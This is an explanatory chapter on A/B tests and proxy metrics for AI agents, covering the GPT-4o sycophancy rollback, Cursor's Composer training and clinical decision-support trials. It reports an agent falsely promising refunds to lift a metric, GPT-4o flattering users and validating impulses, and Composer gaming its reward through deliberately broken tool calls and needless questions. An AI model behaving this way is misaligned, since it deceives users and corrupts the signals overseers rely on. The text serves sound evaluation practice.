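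A team can also estimate its prior from past experiments. This makes estimated gains less exaggerated and, combined with Bayes factor stopping, can control false discoveries across many metrics. Spotify found in simulations that a good prior of this kind gave the most accurate estimates of any method it tested, but priors based only on past winners, or on a mixture of different programmes, made estimates worse. Even with the best possible prior, Bayesian tests detected no more real effects than group-sequential tests did. Spotify still uses non-Bayesian methods because it doesn't think the benefits justify maintaining two systems.

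Estimating such a prior can take more than 200 past experiments. A team with a new agent will rarely have that many. Its early experiments also probably had larger effects than its next ones will, so a prior based on those early experiments would shrink new estimates too little.

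## When a winning variant is not better for users

A well-run experiment can show that a new variant raised a metric. The decision to release it rests on a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Random assignment and sound statistics identify the variant's effect on the recorded metric.
2. The metric rises when users benefit and falls when they are worse off.
3. The effect measured during the experiment lasts.
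4. Any harm outside the metric is small.

Correct assignment, large samples and honest stopping rules support only the claim about the recorded metric. Suppose the shop counts a request as resolved if the customer closes the chat without asking for a person. Its new prompt makes the agent promise that a refund is on its way, even when the payment system has rejected it. The recorded resolution rate rises from 70% to 74%, but the share of customers who actually get what they asked for falls by 1 point. The measured gain then has three parts:

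measured gain = gain in benefit + (gain in metric − gain in benefit) + sampling error

In this example, the benefit to customers falls by 1 point and the part in brackets is 5 points, so the measured gain is 4 points. With 1,250 conversations per group, the 95% interval around that gain runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. With 125,000 per group, it runs from 3.6 to 4.4. More traffic reduces only the sampling error, so the shop would become more confident in the measured gain even though the benefit to customers fell.

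### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people to please them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

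OpenAI reviewed new models in four ways before release.

| Review | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaved in hands-on use | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
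| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred responses from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

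The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored version was one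 of them.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B results look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

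### Which premises failed

OpenAI erred by treating ratings, preferences and return visits as signs of benefit, when flattery can raise all three. It also had no release test for sycophancy, so it had little basis for assuming that harm its metrics did not measure was small. Neither account suggests that OpenAI assigned users incorrectly or misread the A/B results.

It is less clear whether the measured effect faded. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. But Low (2025) reposted a Wall Street Journal report in which a person who worked on the model said training on user feedback produced a "wow" bump in daily users. If that rise lasted, a longer experiment on the same metric would only have strengthened the case for release.

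Measuring signs of distress in conversations could have helped, and ChatGPT had enough traffic to do it, with 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a variant doubled that rate, an experiment with about 34,000 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, although a classifier's false alarms would raise the number of users needed. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

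Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases span a much longer period than the few days when HH was live, and we can't infer from them how often the model caused a crisis, but they show that the possible harm was far more serious than irritating praise.

### Whether A/B testing favours keeping users over helping them

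Some critics see the GPT-4o update as an example of a general tendency. They argue that a company that keeps only the variants that bring users back is running a slow form of evolution that selects for return visits. A variant can bring people back by being more useful, but also by flattering them, ending each answer with another question, hiding uncertainty that might send them to a competitor, or encouraging emotional attachment. Usefulness is hard to improve, so the other routes may win more often, even if nobody intends it.

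The best objection is that people return to tools that help them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes this case, but adds that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do, since less time in the product is often a sign of success.

The objection and the argument can both be right. Suppose a company tests ten variants and releases the one with the best return rate. Each variant's effect on that rate is the sum of two independent parts, one from helping users and one from flattering them. If both parts have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner raises the return rate by 2.2 points on average, half from each part. If helpfulness is harder to change and its part has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the average gain is 1.7 points, with 0.3 from help and 1.4 from flattery. Users then get a model that is slightly more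 helpful and much more flattering. The split depends on how much the variants differ in helpfulness and in flattery, which the return rate doesn't measure.

A second objection is that A/B tests are too weak to shape a model much, since each test does little more than decide whether to keep one update. That is a good objection when tests are occasional, but companies also train directly on users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict signals such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used some of those predictions to choose training examples. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The characters also got better at following instructions, with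 violations falling from 26.6% to 5.8%, so engagement and at least one kind of quality can improve together.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, objects to the suspicion that OpenAI made GPT-4o flattering on purpose. People who train models' behaviour at several AI companies told Lambert that they weren't thinking about retention at all. Lambert blames the common habit of trusting what is measurable over a tester's instinct. This defends well against the charge of malice, but the people approving releases still select for whatever they reward. By April 2025, ChatGPT's managers had come to treat the rate at which users returned as an important measure, and that October they set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman also called for "better use of user signals".

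*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises suits that eight US states filed in October 2026. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to raise engagement and build dependency. Proving these allegations would require evidence of intent, which an A/B test doesn't provide. The case that these behaviours put users at risk is much stronger than the case that OpenAI deliberately planned to manipulate them.

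### Cursor's live training of Composer

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated training can reproduce a programmer's computer well, but not the programmer's behaviour. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. It runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, and releases it if scores have not fallen significantly. The cycle takes about five hours.

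An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results.

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three metrics improved, though Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or intervals. The first two are probably close to the signals that Cursor trains on, so their improvement is better evidence that the training achieved its target than that Cursor chose the right target.

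Composer also found two ways to earn reward without doing better work. The first relied on Cursor's original practice of discarding any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example couldn't count against it.

A simple reward scheme shows why breaking calls increased the model's reward. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. On a task with a 30% chance of success, trying scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. The model scores higher by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as failures. In this scheme they would then score −1, so trying would be better on any task with some chance of success.

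The other exploit was harder to recognise because the behaviour is sometimes good. Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but its reward function never discouraged further questions. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

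Avoiding hard tasks can also make an A/B metric look better. Suppose users keep 90% of edits on 60 easy tasks and 50% on 40 hard ones, so 74 of 100 edits survive. If the model asks questions instead of attempting the hard tasks, 54 of 60 edits survive. The survival rate rises from 74% to 90%, but users end up with 20 fewer useful edits. Cursor needs to track how often the agent edits as well as how long its edits last.

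Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit therefore serves as a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but that condition is hard to meet. Programmers can spot bad results more easily than people seeking personal advice, because bad code often fails visibly. But Cursor caught the needless questions by watching the editing rate, and code with a bug that no user notices will still earn a reward.

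### Checking a proxy against verified outcomes

A proxy metric stands in for a benefit that is slow or difficult to measure. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) defend using next-day retention, the share of users who come back the next day, as a proxy for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They used AI agents to propose new prompts, tested them in eight A/B cycles of about 48 hours each, and chose winners by retention. Clinical questionnaires would have measured the benefit more directly, but many users don't complete them, and those who do may be unusual.

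Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that retention is correlated with benefit. Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* that users who engaged more with Ash improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. Ash may be the cause, but people who are already recovering may also find it easier to keep using an app. In a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but lonely people may have used it more. Neither correlation can show what would happen if a new prompt made the same person return more often.

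Stronger evidence comes from experiments that measure both the proxy and the outcome. Studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, did this for AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. When GPT-4.1 was the grader, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so relying on it alone would have exaggerated the benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

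In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They assigned clinicians rather than patients because a clinician can't forget the tool's advice between patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

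| Measure | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | Odds 1.74 times as high |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | Odds 1.71 times as high |
| Patient satisfaction | Same median score, 4.0 |
| Treatment failure | 2.2%, compared with 2.0% without the tool |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted odds were lower with the tool even though the raw failure rate was not, probably because the two groups' patients were spread very differently across clinics. One large clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

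The trial doesn't rule out that better notes help patients. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, even if outcomes for patients of the same clinician were independent, and the trial had about 4,700. A team that releases such a tool because clinicians write better treatment plans is making a reasonable bet but can't yet claim that patients recover more often. The tool ran on GPT-4o, and a current model might do better.

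Satisfaction was a poor measure here for a different reason than with ChatGPT. Patients never saw the tool and had little way to judge whether a treatment plan was appropriate, so their ratings didn't reflect an improvement that experts could see.

The shop's outcomes are easier to verify than a patient's recovery. In each experiment, the shop can check a random sample of resolved requests against payment and delivery records. After several experiments, it can see whether the prompts that raised its resolution rate also raised the share of customers who got the right refund or parcel.

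### Effects that fade or grow

A novelty effect is users' response to change itself, which fades as they get used to the new version. Suppose the shop's new prompt leads by 4 points in the first week, by 3, 2 and 1 in the next three weeks, and stays at 1. A one-week experiment would measure a gain four times the lasting one, and a four-week average would still be 2.5 points.

Learning can have the opposite effect. At Penda, AI Consult's benefit grew after an initial period, once managers began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered the most serious warning fell from 45% to 35%, as clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. An experiment confined to the first weeks would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

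To separate these effects, the shop can plot the difference between the groups against the time since each customer first used the agent in the experiment. Calendar weeks are less useful because the fourth week also includes customers who arrived that week. Comparing new and existing customers also helps, since new customers never used the old version. The shop should still count customers who stop writing to the agent in their original group. Otherwise, a variant that drives unhappy customers away will seem to improve with time.

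A long-term comparison group, or holdout, can show whether a gain lasts. The shop releases the new prompt but keeps a random 5% of customers on the old one for several months. At 1,000 conversations a day, 90 days gives about 4,500 conversations with the old prompt and 85,500 with the new one. The minimum detectable effect is then about 2 points, or more if many customers return. This holdout is large enough to detect the loss of a 4-point gain, but not a 1-point gain.

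Holdouts are especially useful for measuring a long series of releases. Adding up the winning results from Ash's eight cycles gave a 29.4% relative gain in next-day retention. Zhu and colleagues shrank the estimates to correct for selecting variants that won partly by luck, which reduced the gain to 13.2%. Only two of the eight cycles were convincing on their own. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was changing in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues rightly decline to treat this rise as confirmation of their estimate. Keeping a random group of users on the original prompt throughout would have measured the combined effect on retention directly, but not the effect on users' health.

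A new version of Composer may replace the last one within hours, so no single version is live long enough to have a measurable long-term effect. To test the training programme as a whole, Cursor could keep some users on a fixed version for a few months and compare them with users who receive every update. The users on the fixed version would miss improvements, so Cursor should still give them security fixes and end the comparison if the gap between the groups becomes large.

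### Guardrail metrics

Guardrail metrics are metrics that must not worsen beyond a set limit. A team can choose them by asking how an agent might raise the main metric without helping anyone, then measuring that behaviour.

| How the shop's resolution rate could mislead | Guardrail |
|---|---|
| The agent announces refunds that haven't gone through | Promised refunds that the payment system confirms |
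| Customers can't reach a person | Requests for a person that the agent doesn't pass on |
| The agent avoids difficult requests | Share of requests on which it takes action |
| The agent gives in to false claims | Refunds that break the shop's policy |

The limit works like the margin in a non-inferiority test. Suppose 5% of conversations lead to a complaint, and the shop will accept a rise of at most 1 point. To have an 80% chance of passing a harmless variant, it needs

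n = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 7.84/0.01² ≈ 7,450 conversations per group

which takes 15 days. An experiment with 1,250 per group can detect a 5-point gain in resolution, but the interval for complaints would extend 1.7 points either side of the estimate. Unless complaints happened to fall noticeably, the shop couldn't rule out a rise of more than 1 point. A guardrail may therefore determine how long the experiment has to run.

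Some harms are too rare for an ordinary experiment to detect. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. They warn that the lack of a visible difference in their trial is not evidence of equal safety. For harms like these, evaluators have to rely mainly on tests before release and investigation of each case.

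Ash's release rule puts safety before retention. Zhu and colleagues first exclude any prompt that does worse on offline tests for safety or sycophancy. They then promote the remaining prompt with the largest gain in retention, or keep the old one if none improves on it. OpenAI's process lacked such a rule for sycophancy in April 2025. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the problem was foreseeable.

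### Averages that hide harm to some users

A variant can help most users and seriously harm a few. Suppose a new version raises the success rate by 2 points for 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%. The average still rises by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 points. Lambert similarly raises the possibility that the GPT-4o update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

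If the shop knows which customers might be affected, it can analyze their results separately. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 360 of these customers in each group. If they make up 5% of all customers, each group needs about 7,100 customers in total. The shop should define these customers in advance, using a trait such as language or the topic of an earlier request.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that sycophantic models are most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population. A company can't easily ask users whether they are in that group, and inferring it from their conversations would be intrusive. It can instead measure harm across all users, with the privacy protections that live monitoring needs, and test the model before release in conversations with simulated vulnerable users.

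Even with perfect data, a better average isn't enough to justify launching a variant, because a small convenience for millions of people may not justify a severe injury to a few hundred. If the company sets a separate limit for severe harm, it has to make that judgement openly, before it sees how much the main metric has improved.

### Giving reviewers the right to block a release

Guardrails catch only the problems that someone thought to measure. OpenAI's testers noticed a fault that the company had no metric for, which is the best argument for letting expert reviewers stop a release. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, most often because the data measure the wrong thing.

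There is a reasonable case against relying on testers' instincts. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica accepts that experts may be better than benchmarks at detecting subtle changes, but doubts that their judgements of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about how risky an update is. The GPT-4o testers look wise in hindsight, but OpenAI hasn't reported how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

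The value of a veto depends on that record. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed releases are harmful, and reviewers object to 8 of the harmful ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. Only 31% of their objections are correct. The veto is still worthwhile if an objection usually delays a release by a week and a correct one prevents harm to many people. If the reviewers object to half the releases of each kind, their objections are no better than chance, and the company should find other reviewers or give them better instructions.

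An objection is most useful when it leads to a measurement. A reviewer who finds a model too flattering can collect examples, and engineers can then test how often the old and new versions agree with false statements or praise bad plans. The company holds the release until the engineers have the results. If managers want to overrule the reviewer, they should have to record their reasons.

The timing of the review also matters. OpenAI's tone team gave its verdict on HH when managers already had a favourable A/B result, and they followed that result over the team's verdict. At Ash, clinicians review each prompt before the experiment begins, so a prompt they reject never reaches users and there are no retention figures to support it.
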